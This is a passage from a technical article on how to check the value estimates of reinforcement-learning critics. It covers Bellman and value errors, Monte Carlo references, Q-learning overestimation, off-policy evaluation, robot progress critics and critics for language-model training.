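How much harm this does depends on the training method. Bellman residual minimisation trains a critic to minimise the squared Bellman error on the dataset by adjusting the estimates on both sides of the equation. In the two-state example, it can reduce the error by moving the unchecked estimate for state 1 toward whatever value makes the equation balance at state 0. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only $Q(s,a)$. It holds the right-hand side, or target, fixed by computing it with a separate copy of the network, which it updates as training goes on. It can't move a target to make the equation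 balance, but it will still learn a wrong value from a wrong target.

### The experiment on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether these problems occur in practice on five standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which an agent controls the joints of a simulated body such as the running HalfCheetah. The target policy, whose values the critics had to learn, had no randomness and came from an agent trained for 3 million steps. The data came from the behaviour policy, a noisy version of the target policy. At noise level 0.3, for example, it took a random action 30% of the time and otherwise added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the target policy's action. Each dataset held a million transitions.

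The team trained critics by Bellman residual minimisation and fitted Q-evaluation, and also on Monte Carlo returns when the data came from the target policy. To get the true values, they reset the simulator to a recorded state and action and ran the target policy for 1,000 steps. One run was enough because nothing was random. They divided the value error by the average true value for the task, so a value error of 0.5 means the estimates are off by half that average. The Bellman errors are mean squared errors.

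The results for HalfCheetah show how far the two errors can diverge:

| Noise in the data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

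At a noise level of 0.5, fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error 1,600 times as large as residual minimisation's but a value error half as large. Someone choosing by Bellman error would have picked the critic with the larger value error. As the data got noisier, residual minimisation's Bellman error fell from 2.02 to 0.09, while its value error rose from 0.36 to 0.50. The differences at a noise level of 0.5 were larger on Humanoid. Residual minimisation had a Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 0.63 there, while fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 483.69 and a value error of 0.10. Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on all 25 noisy datasets.

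Several fitted Q-evaluation training runs also diverged on HalfCheetah at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2, and the team left them out of the averages. This makes the comparison between the two methods somewhat too favorable to fitted Q-evaluation, but it doesn't affect the finding that a critic with a tiny Bellman error can be badly wrong.

Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because the ordering also failed without any. In a separate test, the team trained critics on one complete run of the target policy, with every relevant transition included. On HalfCheetah, the average absolute errors were as follows:

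| Training method | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo returns | 2.76 | 2.75 |

In plots of the run, the critic trained by residual minimisation was wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts for long stretches, which produces the cancellation described above. Over the five tasks, its value error was 38 to 77 times its Bellman error, while the ratio for Monte Carlo training stayed between 0.7 and 1.5. On Ant and Humanoid, however, the Monte Carlo critic had both the smallest Bellman error and the smallest value error, so the ranking was not reversed on every task.

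*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model of capital investment whose best policy has a known formula. The simulation used 2,000 transitions from that policy and measured the value error over all 4,795 state-action pairs. Reducing the Bellman error on those transitions did not bring the estimates close to the true values elsewhere.

### Where the Bellman error is a useful guide

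The same experiments also provide some evidence in favour of the Bellman error. Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics trained by the same method, measuring Bellman error and value error on data from the target policy. For residual minimisation, the correlation between the two errors was 0.74 on Hopper and at least 0.95 on the other four tasks. For fitted Q-evaluation, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four tasks, but only 0.11 on Humanoid, even after the team removed the 30% of critics with the highest Bellman errors. They suggest that critics trained in the same way have similar biases, so the cancellation affects them all about equally.

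The correlations did not hold after a small change in the data. When the team measured both errors on data with a noise level of 0.1, the correlation for residual minimisation turned negative on all five tasks, between −0.46 and −0.83. For fitted Q-evaluation, it ranged from −0.90 to 0.85. So the Bellman error can be informative when an engineer compares several versions of one critic on fresh data from the policy it evaluates, but it may be misleading on old data from another policy. According to *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026), Geist and colleagues found in 2017 that the Bellman error was also a poor guide for policy search unless the data matched the states and actions of the best policy.

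With fresh data, an inspector can also keep the signs of the errors. The discounted errors along a complete run add up to the difference between the first value estimate and the observed return, as in generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda = 1$. Adding them up tests the first estimate against a Monte Carlo reference, the subject of the next section, rather than checking the estimates against one another.

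### Chance makes the Bellman error hard to measure

In the MuJoCo tests, neither the simulator nor the target policy involved chance, so each temporal-difference error was also the Bellman error. In most tasks, the Bellman error is an average over several possible next states, and the data usually show only one of them. Squaring the observed temporal-difference errors then gives too high a figure. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, state the size of the excess, which is the variance of the target:

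$$\mathbb{E}\,[\delta^2] = \epsilon^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,]$$

In the coin-toss corridor, the correct value of cell 3 is 0.74. After one toss, the target is either 1 or $0.9 \times 0.52 = 0.47$. The correct critic has a Bellman error of 0, but each of its temporal-difference errors is about 0.26 in size, or 0.07 when squared.

This excess differs between critics because the target's variance depends on the critic's own estimates, so a wrong critic can score better than the true values. Suppose that an episode starts in state A, moves to B or C with equal probability, and then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Without discounting, the true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Their squared temporal-difference error is 0.25 on the first step and 0 on the second, an average of 0.125. A critic that keeps 0.5 for A but gives 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C has an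 error of 0.0625 on both steps. Its average error is half that of the true values because its estimates change more smoothly, even though two of the three are wrong. For this reason, *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) calls squared temporal-difference error generally unsuitable for comparing candidates.

An unbiased estimate of the Bellman error needs two independent next states from the same starting point. Someone with a simulator can reset it and sample again, but a log of past events contains only one outcome. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the Bellman error can't be estimated from such data without further assumptions. The usual solution is to assume that a second model can learn the average target, and to compare the critic with that model's predictions.

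### The case for Bellman errors in choosing between critics

Zitovsky and colleagues took this route and argue that researchers had given up on Bellman errors too soon. They wanted to choose the best of many trained Q-functions using only logged data. Their method, supervised Bellman validation, trains a separate network for each candidate to predict the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ from the current state and action. A network trained on squared error learns the average of its targets, so this removes most of the noise. The method then measures the gap between the candidate's values and these predictions on held-out data.

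They tried it on recorded play from four Atari games, usually with 100 candidate policies for each dataset. A score of 100% means the method's top five choices were the five best candidates, and 0% means they were the five worst.

| Selection method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman validation | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
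| Fitted Q-evaluation | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

The last row need not contradict the MuJoCo results, in which fitted Q-evaluation did well. Here the team used it to predict how much reward each candidate's policy would earn, and ran it on only one dataset per game because of the computation required. It tended to rank candidates with a small network higher, although the best ones in three of the games had a larger network. Its results also depend on training settings that one can't tune without already knowing how well the candidates perform. On a bicycle-balancing task, changing these settings raised the score of its top choices from 0.24 to 0.88.

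Zitovsky and colleagues also prove that a small Bellman error implies a small value error if the data include every action in every state often enough. The bound on the value error still contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, and it gets looser as the rarest state-action pair gets rarer. They give three reasons why earlier attempts might have failed: noisy measurement, too little variety in the data, and candidates that were all poor. The last appeared in a toy problem with four states. Among the candidates with high Bellman errors, the one with the lowest error had a return of only 0.185, while another had a return of 0.953. Bellman error became useful once the candidates included some with errors near zero.

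The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Fujimoto and colleagues' counterexamples involve missing data or a comparison across training methods, one of which minimises the quantity used as the score. The Atari candidates were all versions of DQN, trained on varied data, and the test was whether the chosen policies played well, which doesn't show that their values were accurate. The Atari method also takes almost a week per dataset on six A100 graphics processors, and it can't yet tune actor-critic agents.

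Later work has mostly looked for easier or safer ways to choose among candidates. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) finds that selection by Bellman error needs stricter conditions than estimating each policy's return, but is much easier to tune. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) uses several candidate simulators to generate possible average targets, which include the right one if one of the simulators is correct. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* describes LSTD-Tournament, which compares Q-functions in pairs and uses the candidates to test one another, so no separate model has to be trained. The candidate these methods select may still be far from the true values.

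### When no amount of data is enough

All of these methods assume that the critic's input identifies the state. If the input leaves out part of the state, the Bellman error can be impossible to learn from any amount of data, as Sutton and Barto showed in their textbook with a pair of small examples.

In the example with a coin flip, state A always leads to state B with a reward of 0. From B, a fair coin flip determines whether the agent returns to A with a reward of 1 or stays in B with a reward of −1. The example with a hidden state splits B into two states, B1 and B2, that give the critic the same input. A leads to either with equal probability. B1 always returns to A with a reward of 1, while B2 always gives −1 and leads to B1 or B2 with equal probability. Someone who saw only the letters A and B and the rewards could not tell the two processes apart, because each sequence has the same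 probability in both.

If the critic estimates 0 for every state, the Bellman error in the coin-flip example is 0 and the estimates are correct, because the rewards from B average 0. In the hidden-state example, B1 always gives 1 and B2 always gives −1, so the same estimates have a squared Bellman error of 1 in both states and an average of 2/3 over the three states. The Bellman errors therefore differ even though the two examples produce identical data. The estimates with the lowest Bellman error also differ. As the discount approaches 1, that estimate for A approaches −0.5 in the hidden-state example, while in the coin-flip example it is 0.

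The size of the value error can't be learned in this situation either, but the estimates that minimise it can. The average squared gap between the estimates and the observed returns equals the squared value error plus the variance of the returns. The critic doesn't affect that variance, so the estimates that minimise the gap also minimise the value error.

This problem matters for agents that see only part of their surroundings. A single frame of Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is moving, which is one reason to give the network several frames at once. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) addresses the problem by redefining the Bellman error so that it uses only functions of what the critic observes. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) proposes a similar quantity,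 the Bellman risk, which averages over all the hidden states that could produce an observation. The Bellman risk can be determined from data, and in one of the paper's examples it also leads to better decisions than the value error does.

In that example, an agent stands next to a corridor whose cells all look the same. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 1. Going right leads through the corridor, where entering each cell costs 1 and leaving at the far end pays as much as the corridor has cells. With five cells, an agent that keeps going right has true values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 along the way. The value of entering is $-1 + 1 = 0$, so the agent should go left. The critic, however, must give all five cells the same value:

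| What the critic minimises | Shared value | Apparent worth of going right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value error | 3 | 2 | Right (wrong) |
| Bellman error | 5 | 4 | Right (wrong) |
| Bellman risk | 1 | 0 | Left (correct) |

The average of the five values is the most accurate single number for the corridor, but only the first cell's value affects the agent's choice, because the agent always enters there.

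### Accurate values can still rank states wrongly

*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) shows that the same thing can happen with only two states, even when the agent fully observes the state. State 1 has a reward of 0 and state 2 a reward of 1. From either state, one action leads to state 2 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, so the best policy always takes the first action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values under this policy are 6 for state 1 and 7 for state 2.

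The critic has a single feature, which equals 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and a single weight $w$. Its estimates are therefore $2w$ and $w$. The weight that minimises the squared value error, averaged over the time the policy spends in each state, is

$$w^* = \frac{3 + \gamma}{9(1-\gamma)}$$

At a discount of 0.9, $w^*$ is 4.33, which gives estimates of 8.67 for state 1 and 4.33 for state 2. Each estimate is off by 2.67, and the worse state gets the higher value. An agent that chose its actions with this critic would prefer state 1 and follow the worst policy available. With $w = -1$, the estimates are −2 and −1. Both are off by 8, but they are in the right order, so an agent that followed them would act perfectly. Since $w^*$ is positive for every discount below 1, the best fit always ranks the states in the wrong order.

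Baxter and Bartlett chose the feature to produce this result, and a deep network could give the two states separate values. But a network trained on a large task also has errors, and it can rank options wrongly where those errors are larger than the difference between the options' true values, which is only 1 in this example. Conversely, adding 100 to every estimate makes them inaccurate without changing any choice between actions. An inspector who cares about decisions therefore needs to test the ranking separately, as researchers do with language-model critics by checking whether they score better attempts higher.

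## Measuring value error by running the policy

An inspector who can run the agent can measure its value error directly. The average return over many runs from the same state, called a Monte Carlo reference, estimates the state's true value without relying on the critic.

### The procedure

1. Fix the policy. Freeze the agent's weights and use the rule for choosing actions that the critic's values describe. For a Q-learning agent, this is the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent keeps taking random exploratory actions, its returns will usually be lower and the critic will look too optimistic.
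2. Choose the states, usually by sampling them from fresh episodes, and record the critic's estimate for each.
3. Restore each state by loading a saved copy of the simulator, along with anything the agent carries over from earlier steps, such as the last four frames of an Atari game.
4. Run the policy $n$ times from there. Use new random numbers each time, because a saved copy may include the random number generator, which would make all the runs identical.
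5. Add up the discounted rewards of each run and average the $n$ returns.
6. Subtract this average from the critic's estimate.

One run is enough if the policy and the environment are both deterministic, as in the MuJoCo tests of the previous section. The procedure also suits language models, because an evaluator can feed them the same text again.

### How many runs are enough

The average of $n$ returns still varies by chance. Its standard error, the typical distance between the average and the true value, is

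$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single return. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, then $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance of success. At $p = 0.5$, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{20} = 0.11$ with 20 runs and $0.5/\sqrt{256} = 0.03$ with 256. To halve it, an inspector needs four times as many runs.

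This noise makes critics look worse than they are. The average squared gap between an estimate and the reference is the squared value error plus $\sigma^2/n$, so even a perfect critic would typically appear off by 0.11 in the example with 20 runs. An inspector can estimate $\sigma^2/n$ from the spread of the returns and subtract it from the average squared gap.

The best way to divide a fixed number of runs among states depends on what is being measured. To find out whether a critic's estimates are too high or too low on average, one run from each of 1,000 states is better than 20 runs from each of 50, because the noise averages out across states and the larger sample of states better represents the policy's experience. Finding out which states the critic gets wrong requires many runs from each state.

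### Time limits, discounting and missing resets

Simulators often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, so the reference misses the rewards that would have followed. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on every step forever, and the discount is 0.99. The true value is 100. If the simulator stops at step 1,000, a run that starts at step 900 returns only 63, and a correct critic seems to overestimate by 37. A run with 1,000 steps ahead of it falls short by only 0.004. The inspector can reset the step counter after restoring a state, or leave out states near the limit. Adding the critic's estimate at the cut-off would also account for the missing rewards, but would bring the critic's own errors into the reference. If the time limit is a real rule of the task, the shorter return is correct, and the critic needs the remaining time as an input.

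The reference must also use the same discount and rewards that the critic was trained with. Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so their value estimates don't predict the game score.

If a simulator cannot restore a state, the inspector can still run whole episodes from the usual starting point and compare the value estimate at each step with the return that followed. This gives one return per state, which is enough to measure average bias but not the error in any one state. Returns within an episode share most of their rewards, so 1,000 states from one episode are much weaker evidence than one state from each of 1,000 episodes.

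### What each measure misses

Suppose four states have success rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, measured over enough runs that the noise is negligible. The table shows how four critics score on these states.

| Critic's estimates | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Explained variance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Undefined |
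| 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.56 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The mean error, or bias, is the average of estimate minus reference. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so three of these critics have no bias even though most of their estimates are wrong. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors without their signs, which prevents cancellation, but it can't distinguish a critic that is always too high from one that is wrong in both directions.

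Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,[\,G - V_w(s)\,]}{\mathrm{Var}\,[\,G\,]}$$

The first critic scores 1 despite being wrong in every state, because a constant error has no variance. But a perfect critic scores well below 1 when $G$ is a single return, because no critic can predict the random part of a return. In the coin-toss corridor, the correct values have an explained variance of 0.16 if the three cells appear equally often. They would score 0.95 if each $G$ were the average return of 100 runs. Explained variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the returns are.

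The score also depends on what is used as $G$. Training programs often report explained variance against the critic's training target, which may contain the critic's own estimates. In one experiment from *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a language model's critic was trained on such a target, with $\lambda = 0.99$. Its explained variance quickly approached 1, but the policy's training remained unstable. According to the paper, this score doesn't imply that the critic accurately predicts the observed return. Training the critic on the final reward instead made the policy's training more stable, and explained variance then measured how well the critic's predictions fit actual outcomes.

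A calibration curve shows whether a critic's estimates match the average returns that follow. The inspector groups states by their estimates and plots each group's average return against its average estimate. If a critic is calibrated, states with estimates near 0.7 lead to success about 70% of the time. Calibration doesn't measure whether a critic ranks states correctly. The second critic in the table is perfectly calibrated because it estimates 0.5 for every state and the average success rate is 0.5, but its estimates don't distinguish between states. The third puts all four states in the right order, even though it is badly calibrated and gives 0.56 to a state with a success rate of 0.8.

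Rank agreement measures only whether the critic puts states or actions in the right order. The usual score for states is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the critic's order matches the reference and −1 when it is exactly reversed. For actions, the inspector restores one state, forces each action in turn, lets the policy continue, and checks whether the action the critic rates highest earns the highest average return. A critic can do well on states and badly on actions, because a state near the goal is usually much better than one far away, while two actions in the same state may differ only slightly. Small differences also take many runs to measure. If two actions lead to success 50% and 55% of the time, 256 runs of each give a difference with a standard error of 0.044, almost as large as the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to half the difference takes about 800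 runs of each action.

### Critics that fit their targets and miss the returns

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), using agents trained with PPO and a related method, TRPO. Each critic learned to predict a target equal to its previous estimate plus an estimated advantage. On held-out data from the simulated walking robot Walker2d, the critics predicted this target with a small error but were off from the true returns by about 50%. On their training data, their error against the returns was also small, so someone who checked only the training loss or the training data would have missed the problem. If the comparison used single returns, part of the 50% would be due to chance rather than critic error.

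These critics were still useful. A policy's training update is an average over sampled actions, and subtracting a value estimate from each return makes that average less noisy. Ilyas and colleagues compared updates that used the trained critic, no critic, and a much better critic fitted to 5 million samples from the current policy. The better critic reduced the noise substantially, while the trained critic reduced it only a little at the usual 2,000 samples per update. Even so, agents trained without a critic earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with one.

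A critic that fits the values better can improve training further. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) presents a method that periodically makes randomly altered copies of the critic and keeps the one with the lowest error on a batch of the agent's experience. Adding this search to PPO and two other methods made updates less noisy and produced policies with higher returns. The search measured error against noisy returns or the critic's own targets, because the true values are usually unavailable during training.

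### Why Q-learning overestimates

Even if the errors in a critic's estimates average zero, the value function can be too high if the agent takes the maximum of those estimates. Suppose a state has two actions, both with a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is −1 if both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1 otherwise, so it averages $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ instead of the true maximum of 0.

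Q-learning uses this maximum in the target for the previous state, so the excess spreads to earlier states. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes a direct test that added zero-mean random noise to the values used in the targets. The estimates settled above the best possible values when the targets used a maximum, but the noise had little effect when the targets averaged over the policy's actions.

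The overestimate grows with the number of actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver prove that if all $m$ actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest of the $m$ estimates is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

They then measured overestimation in 49 Atari games. During training, they averaged a DQN agent's highest action value in each state over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps. After training, they ran the best policy found for several episodes and averaged the discounted return from every visited state. Without bias, the estimates at the end of training should match these returns, but they were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so far that the plots needed a logarithmic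 scale, and the agent's score fell as they rose. In Pong, the agent played perfectly despite a slight overestimate, which is possible because overestimates change the agent's choices only when they differ between actions.

Double Q-learning, an earlier method, removes the cause by keeping two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to supply its value. In the example with two actions, the second set's estimate for the chosen action is still equally likely to be too high or too low, so it averages 0. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted this to DQN, which already keeps an older copy of its network for computing targets. In their Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the older copy evaluates it. The estimates came much closer to the measured returns, and the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human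 player's score is 100%.

Actor-critic agents for continuous actions, such as joint forces, train the actor to produce actions to which the critic assigns high values, which has an effect similar to computing a maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, checked this on two simulated robots. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes started from states in the agent's stored experience. The critic clearly overestimated the returns. Double DQN's remedy hardly helped, because the policy changed so slowly that the current and older networks gave nearly the same estimates.

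Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two estimates in the target. If each critic is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability, the smaller estimate is 0.5 too low on average. They accept this risk because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates spread less than overestimates. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that later experiments confirmed that this method causes underestimation.

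### Bias in recent value networks

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except Montezuma's Revenge. They attribute this to the older copy of the network being too similar to the current one to provide an independent estimate. Their agent trains two value functions that share most of their layers, and uses each to compute targets for the other. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored higher in 47.

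Reducing bias further did not improve play further, so a critic's average bias is a poor predictor of how well its agent plays. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the two value functions entirely separate networks, the estimates often became too low. This version's aggregate score was 23% above Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the version with shared layers. Giving the separate networks separate training data as well lowered the estimates again and made play substantially worse on the 11 games tested.

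In 2026, researchers were still correcting for overestimation. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces it to uncertainty in the training targets and lowers the targets in proportion to that uncertainty. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially without a step that discards the largest values in the target. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for moderate pessimism. Too much pessimism can reverse the ranking of actions. If two actions are worth 1 and 2, and the critic subtracts 0.1 and 1.5 for uncertainty, it scores them 0.9 and 0.5 and ranks the worse action first. With so many corrections in use, an inspector can't assume that a critic overestimates and has to measure whether its values are too high or too low.

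### Evaluating a policy from logged data

Sometimes nobody can run the policy at all, for instance because it would choose treatments for patients. Off-policy evaluation estimates the policy's returns from a log that another policy produced. The simplest method, importance sampling, weights each logged return by how much likelier its actions were under the policy being studied, $\pi$, than under the logging policy, $\mu$:

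$$\hat{V}^\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\right) G_i$$

Suppose the coin-toss agent in the corridor produced a log of runs from cell 1, and we want the value of always stepping right. One run in eight goes right three times in a row. Such a run returns 0.81 and gets a weight of $1/0.5^3 = 8$. Every other run gets a weight of 0. The average weighted return is $8 \times 0.81 / 8 = 0.81$, which is correct. But in a corridor that took 20 steps to cross, only about one run in a million would get a nonzero weight.

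The method assumes that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take, that the logging policy's action probabilities are known or can be estimated, and that the environment hasn't changed since. The log must also contain whatever the logging policy based its choices on. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, and the log doesn't record how the patients looked, the drug will seem harmful. Fitted Q-evaluation, from the previous section, avoids the huge weights by learning a second value function from the log. But an inspector who uses it as the reference is comparing one learned value function with another, and both may be wrong in the same places.

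A critic trained on logged data may also estimate the value of a different policy from the one in use. The robot system in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) fits its value function to returns from human demonstrations and, later, also from the robot's own attempts. The function therefore estimates the value of the mixture of policies that produced the data. Comparing it with returns from the newest policy alone would make any improvement in the policy look like an error in the critic.

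### Robots and progress through a task

Physical robots are especially hard to test with repeated runs because researchers can't reset objects such as a crumpled shirt to exactly the same state each time. They therefore often compare value estimates with progress through the task. This works best when the value function measures progress. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), the company's announcement of the same robot system, describes a value function that predicts the negative number of steps left until the task is complete. Its estimate rises as the robot makes progress and stays flat when the robot gets stuck.

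In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced value-order correlation, a score for value functions. It is the rank correlation between the value estimates for each frame in a video of an expert completing the task and the order of those frames. An expert should make steady progress, so a good value function should score close to 1. Computing the score requires no rewards or further runs, which let the team test one model on more than 300 tasks.

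A model that only tracked elapsed time would also score 1. Ma and colleagues found that vision-language models shown the frames in order tended to output steadily rising numbers whatever the robot did. They therefore gave the model the first frame as a fixed starting point and shuffled the rest, so that it had to judge progress from the images.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same shortcut by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards. The estimates should rise and then fall. The score is found by computing the rank correlation between the estimates and the correct order for each half, then averaging the two. An estimate that only rises with elapsed time scores 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, averaging 0. TOPReward-32B, which uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete, scored 0.94 on ordinary value-order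 correlation but only 0.25 on this test. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model instructed to lower its estimate when work was undone, scored 0.99 and 0.96 respectively.

A value estimate should drop when the robot makes a mistake, which provides another check. Amin and colleagues show a trace from a laundry-folding episode in which the robot's left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt. The advantage turns negative at that point, before the robot recovers and finishes the task. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned this check into a score in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*. They marked the moments when a person controlling a robot began to correct a mistake, and counted how often a critic valued the states before the mistake above those around the correction.

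| Critic | Value-order correlation | Higher before the mistake | Higher after the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Robometer had the best value-order correlation but almost always missed the drop. Qin and colleagues' own critic, ReTVL, was trained on similar annotations, so its lead on this test is unsurprising. But ReTVL was also more useful for choosing which parts of imperfect demonstrations a robot should imitate. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials with ReTVL, 63% with RECAP-Value and 41% without a critic.

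Value-order correlation misses these drops because they are short. *UR-VC* (2026) describes a method that corrects time-based progress labels for a robot handling cloth. The corrected values fall when the robot's grasp slips and wrinkles return. Although 13.4% of frames have a negative advantage, the values have a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time.

A robot's recovery from a mistake is harder for a critic to judge than the mistake. Liu and colleagues recorded robots that ignored an error, corrected it, or tried to correct it and failed. A critic's estimates counted as correct for a recording only if they moved in the right direction at every stage, including falling again after a failed correction. The best critic met this standard on 39% of the recordings.

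Elapsed time is only a rough reference for progress. *ROVER* (2025) instead calculates progress from the positions of the gripper and the objects. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) reports the absolute error of progress estimates as well as their rank correlation. But even a perfect measure of progress can differ from value. A robot holding a cup firmly and one about to drop it may be equally far through the task but have different chances of finishing it.

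### States the policy rarely visits

Most of these measurements use states that the policy reached, and the critic trained mainly on such states. If an agent in the corridor always starts in cell 2 and steps right, it never visits cell 1. Its critic could give cell 1 a value of 50 and still have no error in any visited state. The wrong value matters when the policy changes, when something pushes the agent off its usual path, or when the agent uses the critic to evaluate a step left.

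A flexible network can make this worse. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the exact true values at a few sampled states. A simple curve missed some of the samples, while a more flexible one passed through all of them but had larger errors in between. The flexible curve would have scored better on a test at the sampled states.

If the simulator can restore states, the inspector can also test unusual ones, either by forcing a few random actions before handing control back to the policy or by starting from states that older versions of the agent reached. Even for rare states, the policy's returns from there are the true values to compare with. It is best to report these errors separately from the average error over visited states.

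With robots, the nearest equivalent is to change the scene. Liu and colleagues varied the lighting, clutter and appearance of the surroundings. The value-order correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.78 for ProcVLM-2B, a critic adapted to each task with one demonstration, but only from 0.99 to 0.97 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so the gap between the two critics grew from 0.08 to 0.19.

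## Checking the critics used to train language models

In language-model training, a critic predicts whether an unfinished answer will end up correct. If a correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and there is no discounting, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. A reward model instead scores how good a text is.

The repeated runs described in the previous section are easy to do with text, because an evaluator can feed a partial answer back to the model and sample as many continuations as the budget allows. The share of correct continuations is the Monte Carlo reference. The evaluator has to use the same length limit and sampling temperature (how random the model's word choices are) as in training, since both affect how often the model succeeds. If the model uses tools, the evaluator also has to restore whatever the tools changed,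 such as files on a disk.

Adding a step to a text is deterministic, so the advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$, and the task is to find $g(4)$. The model tried to find $f(x)$ at $x = 4$, when it needed the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. Its chance of success dropped by 0.6 at that step, and it answered −15 instead of −9. If a critic's values showed this drop, training could penalize that step without penalizing the others.

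### What VinePPO measured

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's critics detect such changes. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems from the MATH dataset and split its answers into short steps, usually a sentence or part of one. After each step they sampled 256 continuations and used their average result as the reference value.

The critics scored well on explained variance, the usual measure, but much worse on other tests. Their explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as a sign that the critics had trained properly. When the team counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference, the critic's accuracy started low and rose only to about 65%. Some of the misses come from noise in the references, since even a perfect critic would be within 0.05 of a 256-run reference only about 88% of the time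 when the true value is 0.5. But many errors were far larger than 0.05, and the critic often gave high values to states from which the model almost never succeeded.

The team also sampled five next steps from the same partial answer and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest reference value. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly by the end.

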